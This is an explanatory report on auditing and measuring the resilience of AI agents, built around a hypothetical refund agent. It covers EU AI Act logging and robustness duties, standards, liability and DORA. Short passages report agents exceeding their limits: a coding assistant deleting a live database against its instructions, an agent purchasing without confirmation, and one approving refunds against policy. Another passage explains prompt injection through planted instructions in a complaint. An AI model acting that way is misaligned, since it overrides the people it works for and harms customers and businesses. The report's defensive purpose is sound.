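# Auditing and measuring the resilience of AI agents for regulators and assurance bodies

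## What agents, resilience and audit mean here

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that read or change outside systems. Shops use agents to settle complaints, and software firms use them to repair code. An agent can move money or delete files without a person triggering each action, so the people who approve or supervise it need records of what it did and measurements of how it performs when something goes wrong. Engineers, auditors and lawyers already have their own terms for these records and measurements, but the terms don't match well across the three fields.

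The term "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading AI companies. OpenAI's focuses on accomplishing tasks independently for a user, while Anthropic's focuses on a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) directing its own steps and use of tools. A fixed script that finishes a job unattended arguably meets OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's, so an assessor should ask early on which kind of system a company means.

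### How an agent works

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result and adjusting, repeated until the agent finishes or needs a person's input. A model, which takes in text and produces text, makes the decisions. The agent also has written instructions, a set of tools, some memory of earlier work, and ordinary software that connects these parts. Engineers call that software the harness, and according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), it covers all the code that runs between one call to the model and the next.

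A hypothetical online shop uses an agent to handle complaints. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, issues a refund through a payment service and sends an email. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) covers Amazon's launch of such agents on 1 December. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, also uses refund requests as a worked example in its guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026).

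Suppose the agent may issue refunds of up to £200 on its own and needs an employee's approval for larger ones. A customer writes that a £60 kettle arrived cracked.

1. The harness puts together a prompt, meaning the text that the model will read. It holds the shop's instructions, a description of each tool, the complaint, and any notes in memory about this customer.
2. The model produces a short piece of structured text that asks for the order look-up tool and gives the order number.
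3. The harness recognises this as a request for a tool, queries the order database and adds the answer to the prompt.
4. The model now has the delivery date and the price. It compares them with the returns policy and asks for a refund of £60.
5. The harness checks the £200 limit and passes the request to the payment service, which moves the money and returns a confirmation.
6. The model drafts an email, the harness sends it, and the loop ends.

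The model only writes text, and the harness turns some of that text into commands, such as one to pay a refund. If a chatbot misreads the returns policy, somebody may still catch the wrong answer it gives the customer, but if the agent misreads it, the shop has already paid the refund. The payment is an external effect, which is a change the agent makes in a system outside itself.

Willison, in *Agents*, cites the writer Chip Huyen's distinction between tools that only read and tools that write. The order look-up only reads, while the refund and email tools write. The shop may be able to recover a refund, but it cannot unsend an email. Reading is also risky, because a stranger wrote the complaint and could have hidden an instruction in it, such as "approve this and all later claims", that the model then follows. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

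Such mistakes do happen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database against its instructions, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An IBM vice president also described a customer-service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds by itself. That account, reported in Digital Today, is an anecdote rather than the result of an investigation.

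A conventional refund program follows branches that a developer wrote in advance. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, so it may handle the same complaint differently on another day. Agents vary in how much freedom they have. DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a discussion paper from four UK regulators, sets out five levels of autonomy, from a "tool" that only responds to requests to an "autonomous actor". The refund agent fits the middle level, the "operator", which handles a bounded job from end to end once someone has authorised it.

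What the assessor examines also matters. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, argues for evaluating the model and the harness together. The evidence for this is fairly good. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison in which the same model used up to 40 times as much text per solved coding task in one harness as in another. That figure mostly concerns cost. The paper also cites another study in which the ranking of models reversed when the harness changed, which is more worrying for an assessor. Someone who has only the model maker's test results therefore knows rather little about the shop's agent.

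### Faults, errors and failures

People who build dependable computers settled their terms long before language models. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) is the standard reference. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

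Suppose the payment service sends the £60 refund but its confirmation gets lost on the way back. The lost confirmation is the fault. The harness now lists the refund as not issued, and that wrong entry is the error. The error has not harmed anyone yet, and the agent can correct it by checking with the payment service whether the refund went through. Checking the outside system in this way is called reconciliation. If the agent retries the refund without checking, the customer receives £120, which is the failure.

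In *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, Laprie describes this as a chain in which one system's failure is a fault for the next. The payment service's failure to confirm was a fault for the agent, and the agent's double refund was a fault for the shop's bookkeeping. Prompt injection also fits this scheme. The weakness that lets the model follow instructions in a stranger's text is an internal fault. Avizienis and colleagues call this kind of fault a vulnerability because it allows an external fault to do harm.

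Many errors never cause failures, and a fault can lie dormant for months. For example, an outdated sentence in the agent's instructions has no effect until a customer's case depends on it. An assessor who counts only failures will therefore miss many errors and dormant faults.

Two parts of the 2004 scheme are hard to apply to agents. First, the scheme counts it as a failure when a system does what its specification requires but the specification is wrong. If the shop forgot to mention its extended Christmas returns period, an agent that turns away a January customer has followed its instructions and still failed. Instructions in everyday language leave many such gaps. Second, the fault is harder to find. An engineer can usually trace a failure in ordinary software to a line of code, but there is usually no such line when a model misreads a clear policy. The hypothesis about the cause may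 be no more specific than "the model got it wrong".

The paper calls the period of incorrect service an outage and the return to correct service a restoration. An outage therefore includes any time when an agent is running without interruption but paying the wrong people.

### Reliability, robustness and resilience

Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent does its task without causing harm. An average success rate measures this poorly. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that always fails on the same tasks can have the same average as one that fails equally often at random. If the shop's agent gets every foreign-currency order wrong, the shop can send those orders to staff, but it has no such remedy for random failures. The average also counts a badly formatted reply and a deleted file as equal failures. Rabanser and colleagues replace the average with twelve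 metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Robustness is how little performance falls when inputs, tools or surroundings change. A robust refund agent reaches the same decision whether the customer writes "my kettle came broken" or "item defective on arrival", and whether the order database lists the price before or after the date.

Resilience is the ability to withstand a disruption, keep working at an acceptable level and recover. The US standards institute NIST collects official definitions, and several require a system to keep operating under stress, "even if in a degraded or debilitated state", and to recover in a time that suits its mission. Robustness does not include recovery. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), which studies people who work with AI and not AI agents, treats both holding performance steady and recovering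 after a loss as resilient responses. A measurement therefore has to record both the depth and the duration of the disruption.

Some invented numbers show how far the two can diverge. Two refund agents each handle 100 complaints an hour and normally settle 90 of them correctly. The payment service then breaks down for an hour. Agent A drops to 54 correct cases and is back at 90 as soon as the service returns. Agent B drops only to 81, but a note in its memory still lists the service as down, and it stays at 81 for three days until somebody clears the note. If robustness is performance under the fault divided by normal performance, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.9. Yet the breakdown cost A 36 cases, and it cost B nine an hour for 72 hours, or 648. B is the more robust agent and much the less resilient one. (Whether 54 in 100 was an acceptable level even for an hour is a decision for the shop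 or its regulator. No test can settle it.)

Published sources use "robustness" and "resilience" more loosely. Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as part of reliability, and describe one part of robustness as resilience to infrastructure failures. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk framework now under revision, discusses robustness together with reliability, and resilience together with security. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the EU's AI Act for treating robustness narrowly, mainly as resilience to technical faults. A company that reports "robustness" may therefore not have measured recovery, and the assessor has to ask whether it did.

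### Auditability, auditing and accountability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case much like the shop's. An agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it for an employee. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The questions are then what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The goal is accountability, which means being able to determine whether the system complied and who answers for a violation. Auditing is the process of working this out from evidence. A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to do that work. The paper divides auditability into five conditions, which concern actions, context, policy, responsibility and the integrity of the record.

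Auditability has to be built in before the agent acts. An audit trail is the stored record of an agent's actions, their context and the approvals behind them. Suppose the shop's trail has no field for approvals, and the agent issues a £350 refund. An auditor can't tell from the trail whether the agent broke the £200 rule, however many other events it contains, and nobody can recover the missing data later.

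The auditor could ask the agent why it paid the refund and would probably get a fluent answer, but that answer would be more text from the same model. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends checking an agent's own explanation against records. For the refund, those would include the payment service's records, which the agent does not write.

Auditability does not produce accountability by itself, since somebody must also carry out the audit and have the power to act on it. The CMA tells businesses that, under UK consumer law, they are responsible for what an AI agent does just as they are for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The business therefore answers to its customers whatever an audit finds, but the audit must still establish what caused the problem and whether the supplier shares the blame.

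Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets stated requirements, given to someone who relies on that system. It is close to what Avizienis and colleagues call dependability, "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". But dependability is a property of the system, so even an excellent agent provides no assurance if the person relying on it has no evidence of its quality.

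### Who examines an agent

EU law distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. If the shop bought its agent from a software company, that company is the provider and the shop is the deployer. Either may have to satisfy several kinds of examiner. Certifiers and external auditors are assurance bodies, which test, audit or certify systems for others.

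| Examiner | What they must decide |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Whether a company broke the law, and what penalty or correction should follow |
| Supervisor (an authority that oversees particular firms continuously, as in banking) | Whether a firm may go on using the agent, and what it must fix first |
| Certifier | Whether the agent, or the firm's way of managing it, meets a published standard and deserves a certificate |
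| Internal auditor | Whether to tell the board that the firm's controls over the agent work |
| External auditor | Whether outsiders can rely on what the firm states about the agent, or on the accounts that its refunds feed into |

These roles overlap, and one agent can fall under several authorities. The DRCF paper gives the example of a retail assistant, which could raise questions of data protection, network security, financial regulation, online safety and consumer law, involving all four DRCF member regulators. A breach of consumer law can bring the shop a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The same paper warns that customers may find it hard to contest an agent's refusal of a refund, so the evidence matters to them too.

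### Questions about the refund agent

Before approving the agent, an assessor would want to know:

- Which model, instructions, tools and harness does the approval cover, and which later changes would end it?
- Does the agent apply customers' legal rights and the shop's own returns policy, with the right time limits and amounts?
- If it receives the same complaint twenty times, how often does it reach the same decision?
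- What does it do when a customer words the complaint oddly, or plants an instruction in it?
- Does software enforce the £200 limit, or does the limit exist only as a sentence in the instructions? How much could the agent pay out in a day by staying just under it?
- If the payment service moves the money and the confirmation never arrives, does the agent check before trying again?
- After a breakdown, how long does it take to return to normal, and how many refunds remain in doubt?
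- Who can stop it, and how quickly?
- What goes into the audit trail, and who could alter it?

After a wrong refund the questions change:

- What did the agent do, in what order, and how many times did the money actually move?
- What text did the model have in front of it, including the version of the returns policy and any notes from memory?
- Did the agent break a rule, or did the rules allow the wrong refund?
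- Where did the fault lie: in the model, the instructions, the order database, the payment service or the customer's message?
- If an employee approved the refund, what did that employee see at the time?
- Could anyone have changed the record since?
- How many other customers had the same fault applied to their cases without complaining?
- Has the shop put the matter right, and has anyone confirmed with the payment service that the correction took effect?

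## What AI law and technical standards require

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets binding rules for the records an AI system produces and for its resilience. Most apply only to "high-risk" systems, and the shop's refund agent is probably not one.

A system can be high-risk either because its intended use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes recruitment and judging people's creditworthiness, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device (Annex I). *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts nine kinds of agent by the laws that apply to their actions. A customer-service agent that processes refunds must meet transparency and data protection rules, but it becomes high-risk only if the company integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. An agent that ranks job applicants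 is high-risk from the start.

Suppose the software company behind the refund agent also sells the shop an instalment agent, which decides which customers may pay for a purchase over several months. It may run on the same model and harness as the refund agent, but the high-risk rules cover it because it assesses creditworthiness. If the shop is in the UK and serves customers in Ireland, the Act still applies, because it covers companies outside the EU whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

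### The new dates

Those rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the recitals, the rules were postponed because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late.

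The postponement covers the parts of the Act on classification, logging, resilience and the duties of providers and deployers. It does not cover the articles on conformity assessment, monitoring after sale or incident reports. But those articles apply to high-risk systems, and the amendment also postponed the rule that makes a system high-risk, so they probably have nothing to apply to before December 2027.

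Older systems get a further concession. If the software company puts its instalment agent on the market in November 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to that agent, or to later copies of the same type, until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Version records therefore matter to an assessor even before any logging duty begins, since a provider that claims the exemption needs to show that the design has stayed the same.

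### Which duties carry a number

The Act puts numbers on keeping and reporting things, and almost none on how well a system must perform.

| Duty | Number in the Act | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic event logs (Art. 12) | None | Which events an agent must log |
| Keep the logs (Arts. 19 and 26(6)) | At least six months | When a longer period is "appropriate" |
| Keep technical documentation (Art. 18) | 10 years after the system goes on the market | – |
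| Achieve accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Art. 15) | None | Metrics, thresholds and recovery times |
| Monitor the system after sale (Art. 72) | None | How often to test, and what result should cause alarm |
| Report serious incidents (Art. 73) | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | How to establish that the agent caused the incident |
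| Repeat the assessment after a substantial modification (Arts. 3(23) and 43(4)) | None | How much change in behaviour counts |
| Renew an outside body's certificate (Art. 44) | Every four years for Annex III uses, every five for Annex I products | – |

### Event logs

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must be technically able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's monitoring after sale and the deployer's monitoring in use.

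Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets minimum log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, and not for an agent that grants credit. The biometric logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result. Article 12 does not mention prompts, tool calls, notes in memory or an employee's approval, and it does not require a tamper-evident log.

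The article's purposes arguably imply most of these fields. For example, it would be difficult to identify a risky situation in the instalment agent's work without knowing what the model had read about the customer. But a provider that logged little more than times and outcomes could argue that it had complied with the article's wording, and an authority would have to rely on the article's purposes to dispute this. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has a guide to record-keeping under the Act, but it cannot make additional fields legally mandatory.

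Both provider and deployer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duty. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Control of an agent's logs tends to be split between organisations. The shop may hold the harness's log, the model company its own record of each call, and the credit agency its record of each query. Articles 12, 19 and 26 do not require anyone to combine these records.

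Six months is also a short time for a dispute. Suppose the agent refuses to let a customer pay in instalments in January and she complains in September. The shop may have deleted the log by then, which would be lawful unless an authority decides that a credit decision called for a longer retention period. The provider would still have the technical documentation, which it keeps for ten years, but that describes how the company built and tested the agent and could not show what the agent did in her case.

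For some agents, an authority can intervene before the deletion. The amendment made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the sole supervisor of most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model, and of systems inside very large online platforms. The Office may order a company to retain all data and documents needed to assess compliance, give access to the system and explain it. It may also appoint independent auditors to help. National authorities remain responsible for an agent that a software company builds on another company's model.

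### Resilience without a threshold

Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses terms from dependability engineering. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system and its surroundings. The article mentions interaction with other systems in particular, so it covers a payment confirmation that gets lost on its way to an agent. It suggests backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness.

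The requirement sets no minimum success rate under faults or maximum recovery time, and it prescribes no test. Its wording is demanding in one respect, since an authority can ask why a provider left out any feasible safeguard. But an assessor has no set level of resilience against which to fail an agent. An agent that returns to normal within an hour of a breakdown and one that takes three days could both come with a file describing sensible precautions.

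Leaving the number out is defensible, because the same article covers exam-marking software, credit agents and medical devices, and a single figure for all of them would be arbitrary. The legislators expected technical standards to supply the detail. Article 15 also requires the Commission to "encourage" benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, but the Commission could fulfil that duty without any benchmark being produced.

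Providers must nonetheless declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind it, in the instructions for use. Article 13, as reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also requires the instructions to give the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system. However, the provider chooses the metric. If it declares that the instalment agent follows the lending policy in 97% of cases, measured with every tool working, the shop can hold it to that figure but does not know how the agent behaves when the credit database is down.

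Article 15 requires resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses to change its behaviour. The attacks it lists include corrupted training data and inputs designed to make the model err. It does not name prompt injection, though the second description seems to fit. Under the amendment, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. This applies only to cybersecurity, so the same paperwork does not show that the system can recover from ordinary faults.

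The human oversight requirements in Article 14 of the EU AI Act also bear on resilience. The people who supervise a high-risk system must, where appropriate and proportionate, be able to interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state". This is difficult when an agent is partway through a task. If someone stops a refund agent after it has sent the money but before it has recorded the payment, the next run may pay again. The system therefore needs a way to reconcile its records with the actions it completed before the stop, and an assessor should test the stop button in the middle of a task.

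### Monitoring and incident reports

A provider must collect and review experience from the use of its system to identify when it needs correcting. Its monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation. The Commission originally had to set a binding template for this plan, but the amendment replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III duties begin. The deployer must also monitor the system. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authority.

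A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A £60 refund paid twice does not qualify. The reporting deadline depends on the kind of harm. If the instalment agent refused people because of their ethnic origin, it would breach fundamental rights, and the provider would have at most 15 days to report it.

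The deadline could be much shorter. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives two days for a "widespread infringement", which roughly means unlawful conduct that harms people across several member states. A faulty agent can easily do this, because every shop's copy has the same fault. The deadline runs from when the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident, and the provider may send an incomplete report first. Somebody therefore has to work out within days whether the agent probably caused the harm, which will be guesswork without a usable log.

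Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes of an incident. This protects the evidence if the system stays unchanged once it is switched off. But an agent that keeps running keeps adding to its memory, and the company that hosts its model may replace the model for unrelated reasons. Neither change is an "investigation", so the rule may not prevent either. To preserve evidence, a provider should save a copy of the agent's memory, instructions and settings, and record the model version, as soon as it learns of an incident.

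### Who checks before sale

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, it must undergo a conformity assessment, which is the process of demonstrating that the system meets the requirements. For hiring, credit and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out this assessment under Article 43 without an outside body.

Notified bodies, which are testing and certification organisations designated by a member state, carry out outside assessments. A provider of biometric systems must use one unless it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, in which case it may choose to assess itself. AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure set by the law on the product. The amendment makes clear that a manufacturer does not need an outside assessment merely because its product contains high-risk AI.

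So the maker of the instalment agent picks the metric, runs the test, decides what result is good enough and signs the declaration. Self-assessment is common in EU product law, and it works better where a standard fixes the test. The practical argument for self-assessment here is limited capacity. Member states were slow to set up their assessment frameworks, according to the amendment's recitals, and an outside check for every hiring and credit system would need many more qualified assessors. The Commission can later require assessment by notified bodies for the other Annex III uses, but in doing so it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough notified bodies are available.

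An authority can still ask the provider to demonstrate conformity afterwards. For most high-risk agents, that request may be the first time anyone outside the company reads the evidence.

### Agents that change after approval

A conformity assessment covers a system as it was when assessed, but agents change afterwards. Under Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. After a substantial modification, the provider must repeat the assessment.

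A change of purpose is usually easy to spot. If the shop told its refund agent to start deciding on instalments, the system would become high-risk and the shop would become its provider, with all the provider's duties. The amendment strengthened the shop's position. The original provider must supply technical documentation, describe known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn the system into a high-risk one.

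Nannini and colleagues argue that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the Act. Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour while it is in use, and it is hard to tell whether such a change is adaptation that the provider anticipated or a substantial modification.

In a hypothetical example, the provider of the instalment agent keeps 200 fictitious applications and runs them every month through a copy of the live agent, including its current memory. The agent refuses 40 of them in January and 58 in June, although the provider has not knowingly changed anything. If the provider has kept good records, it may find that in April the agent wrote itself a note that customers at new addresses often default. It can then delete the note from the copy, rerun the applications and see whether refusals return to 40. Without those records, the provider cannot tell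 whether the cause is the note, an unannounced model update or a new format in the credit agency's replies. It then cannot decide whether the change has affected compliance, which the legal definition depends on.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act would be a weak basis for the argument, because it requires consistent performance throughout the system's life but only at an "appropriate" level. Article 12 supports the argument much better. It requires logs that enable the recording of events relevant to identifying a substantial modification, and if an agent's drift leaves no trace, its logs fail that requirement almost by definition.

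The conclusion seems right, largely because it is limited to agents whose drift is "untraceable", which already implies that they fail. It does not apply to every agent that adapts, and measurement is needed to establish how many agents on the market drift without a trace. The relevant duties begin in December 2027, so "currently" has to mean that such an agent would fail if the rules applied today.

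A provider could reply in two ways. It could deny that drift is "a change to an AI system". This argument works if only the customers have changed, but is much weaker if the agent's memory has. Or the provider could rely on an exemption for systems that continue to learn, under which changes that the provider determined in advance do not count as substantial modifications. The Act does not settle whether writing notes to memory is learning, though Nannini and colleagues count the accumulation of memory as "adaptiveness" within the Act's definition of an AI system. A provider that wanted to use this exemption could set limits beforehand, for instance that the agent will refuse between 35 and 45 of the 200 test applications. June's 58 refusals would fall outside that range, so the provider could not claim to have planned that change.

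### The case for a law that does not name agents

The Act doesn't define agents or impose duties specifically on them. Nannini and colleagues describe this as deliberate, because legislators defined AI systems by function to avoid updating the definition for each new architecture. An agent meets every element of that definition, including varying autonomy and the ability to influence its surroundings. The 2026 amendment brought the term "Agentic AI" into the Act, in a list of codes that records which technologies a notified body is competent to assess. The code creates no duties for providers.

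There is a good case for this design because the leading AI companies disagree about what an agent is, and a legal definition would encourage companies to add a token approval step and claim that their product was not an agent. An agent's architecture is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal profile depends on its field of use, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects. The refund and instalment agents differ in these respects even though they share the same software. General wording can still take autonomy into account, as in Article 14, which requires oversight to match the system's level of autonomy.

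Classifying AI systems by their use can overlook how much power they have. A refund agent with access to a company's whole bank balance stays outside the high-risk rules, while a simple program that ranks job applications falls inside them. Neutral, general wording is defensible in a statute, but it leaves the hard questions to guidance and technical standards. Nannini and colleagues report that by early 2026 the AI Office had still published no guidance specifically on agents, use of tools or changes in behaviour during operation. They cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the standards under development would probably not fully address the risks from agents.

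### The technical standards

A harmonised standard turns a general requirement into something an engineer can follow. The Commission requests it, and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it, put it out for public enquiry and publish it. A provider that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, but only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a provider that doesn't follow one must show by other means that it complies.

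Nannini and colleagues worked from drafts dated January 2026 and described their position in the spring.

| Draft | Subject | Position in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight (Arts. 12–14) | Working draft, not yet in public enquiry |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness (Art. 15) | Working draft, not yet in public enquiry |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Working draft, not yet in public enquiry |
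| prEN 18286 | Quality management (Art. 17) | Public enquiry completed in January 2026 |
| prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging by AI systems, in support of the drafts above | Draft |

Draft European standards are marked "prEN", which changes to "EN" on publication. CEN and CENELEC aimed to finish the standards in the last quarter of 2026, and allowed six of the most delayed drafts to be published straight after a successful enquiry vote. In July the European Union still gave the delay in standards as a reason for moving the dates. An "EN" number alone does not create the presumption of conformity, so an assessor checking a claim of conformity should look for the standard's citation in the Official Journal. The same caution applies to certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

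The quality management standard was the most advanced, but it concerns the provider's organisation. It can require the provider to have a procedure for testing recovery without specifying how quickly an agent must recover. prEN 18229-2 is the important draft for resilience, while prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC 24970 are the important ones for the contents of an agent's log. It is uncertain whether any of them will contain a threshold, because the working drafts were confidential.

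The security draft may also become outdated quickly. According to Nannini and colleagues, the main surveys of attacks on agents appeared too late to be reflected in prEN 18282. They read the Act as requiring someone to restrict an agent's permissions outside the model, in ordinary software. For the refund agent, the £200 limit therefore belongs in the harness or the payment service, where hidden instructions to the model cannot override it. They also recommend that a provider begin with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An assessor could sensibly ask for that inventory first, whatever happens to the standards.

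### Missing records in court

Liability for damages gives companies a separate reason to keep records. The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by defects even if they were not careless.

It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. An example is the damage from burst pipes after a home-heating agent switches off the boiler during a frost. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help the customer whom the instalment agent refused.

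The householder has to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Once she has presented a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court must presume that the agent was defective. It is then up to the manufacturer to rebut this presumption.

A manufacturer that has already deleted the logs can reply that it has nothing to disclose. That is a weak position all the same. If technical complexity makes the householder's task excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect, and it can do the same for the causal link. The manufacturer then needs evidence to rebut her case, and it has thrown that evidence away. A court must also presume a defect where a product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent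 the harm in question, and the Directive's recitals mention a missing logging function that the law required. (For high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's own logging duty supplies such a requirement only once it applies.)

The long period for bringing claims makes the problem worse. An injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity, and the manufacturer normally remains liable for ten years after the product goes on the market. A company that deletes its logs after six months may comply fully with the AI Act and still have no logs to use as evidence in court.

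### Voluntary frameworks in the United States and Singapore

The American and Singaporean governments have each produced work that names agents explicitly, and neither project binds anyone by itself.

In February 2026 NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research into agent security and identity. Identity matters for audit trails because if an agent logs in with an employee's account, the order database will attribute the agent's actions to that employee. NIST does not license or fine companies, so what it produces is binding only if a contract, a government purchaser or another law requires it. Assessors cannot certify an agent against the initiative itself, because it is a programme for producing standards.

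Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess and limit risks in advance, for example by restricting an agent's tools and data, and to make people meaningfully accountable by deciding which actions need human approval. It also recommends using technical controls, testing agents before deployment and monitoring them afterwards, and giving users enough information and training to act responsibly. The shop can apply this guidance more directly than Article 15, because the framework is written for agents that can act on outside systems. The framework is voluntary, but Singapore's existing laws, such as those on data protection, still apply.

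## How financial supervisors measure operational resilience

The EU's AI Act does not specify recovery times, but financial supervisors have for years required firms to quantify theirs. Financial rules rarely mention agents, but they apply to services such as payments, so a bank must keep its payments running whether a clerk, a conventional program or an agent processes them.

The shop in the refund example is not a financial firm, so these rules don't cover it, although they do cover the payment service that moves its money. The shop can still use the measures voluntarily. If a bank buys the same agent to handle complaints about card charges, the rules apply to the agent through the bank.

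### Recovery objectives and impact tolerance

A recovery time objective is the longest a firm plans to take to restore a system after a disruption. A recovery point objective is the most data the firm is prepared to lose, measured in time. If the bank's complaints database breaks at 14:30 and the recovery time objective is four hours, the database must be running again by 18:30. If the recovery point objective is one hour, the bank needs a copy made at 13:30 or later. If the latest copy is from 14:00, the bank loses half an hour of entries, which meets the objective.

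Impact tolerance is the longest a service can be disrupted before the harm to customers becomes intolerable, whichever system failed. For example, a bank might decide that customers can wait at most 24 hours for a decision on a disputed charge. If restoring the database takes four hours, restarting the agent two, and checking half-finished cases another ten, the total of 16 hours is within the tolerance. If the check took 20 hours, the total would be 26 hours and the service would exceed its tolerance, even though both systems were restored just as quickly.

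### The Digital Operational Resilience Act

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, has applied to banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. A firm must set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, taking into account how critical the function is. Under the detailed rules, clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade, must recover critical functions within two hours, and trading venues must keep data loss close to zero. An ordinary bank chooses its own objectives, so an assessor has to check both whether they are sensible and whether the bank meets them.

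DORA requires all but the smallest firms to test, at least once a year, every system that supports a critical or important function. The testers must be independent but may be employees. Suitable tests listed in DORA include vulnerability scans, scenario-based tests and end-to-end tests. A vulnerability scan of the bank's agent would reveal outdated software but not a tendency to misread the refund policy. A scenario-based test could reveal that tendency, provided somebody writes a scenario in which the agent is running but makes errors.

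Authorities also select some firms for threat-led penetration testing, normally every three years. Testers study who might attack the firm and how, then spend at least 12 weeks imitating those attackers against live systems. For the bank's agent, they might hide instructions in a complaint and see whether money moves. A live test gives much stronger evidence than a test on a copy because it includes the real permissions and the staff who are supposed to notice an attack. But three years is a long interval for an agent whose model may change several times a year.

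#### When a wrong refund is a major incident

DORA makes firms classify incidents by their effects. In general, an incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two further thresholds. (A successful malicious intrusion that may lead to data loss can qualify by itself.) The thresholds include:

- more than 10% of the customers who use the service, or more than 100,000 customers
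- more than 10% of the service's usual daily transactions
- a duration of more than 24 hours, or more than two hours of downtime in systems that support critical functions
- effects in at least two member states
- costs of more than €100,000

Duration counts separately from downtime. If the bank's agent wrongly refunds charges for 30 hours to customers in Ireland and Germany, the incident crosses the thresholds for duration and geographical spread even with no downtime. The bank measures duration from when the incident occurs. If it later finds that the incident began before anyone detected it, it must use the start time recorded in its logs or other data. Without a usable log, the bank may not know that the incident has lasted more than 24 hours.

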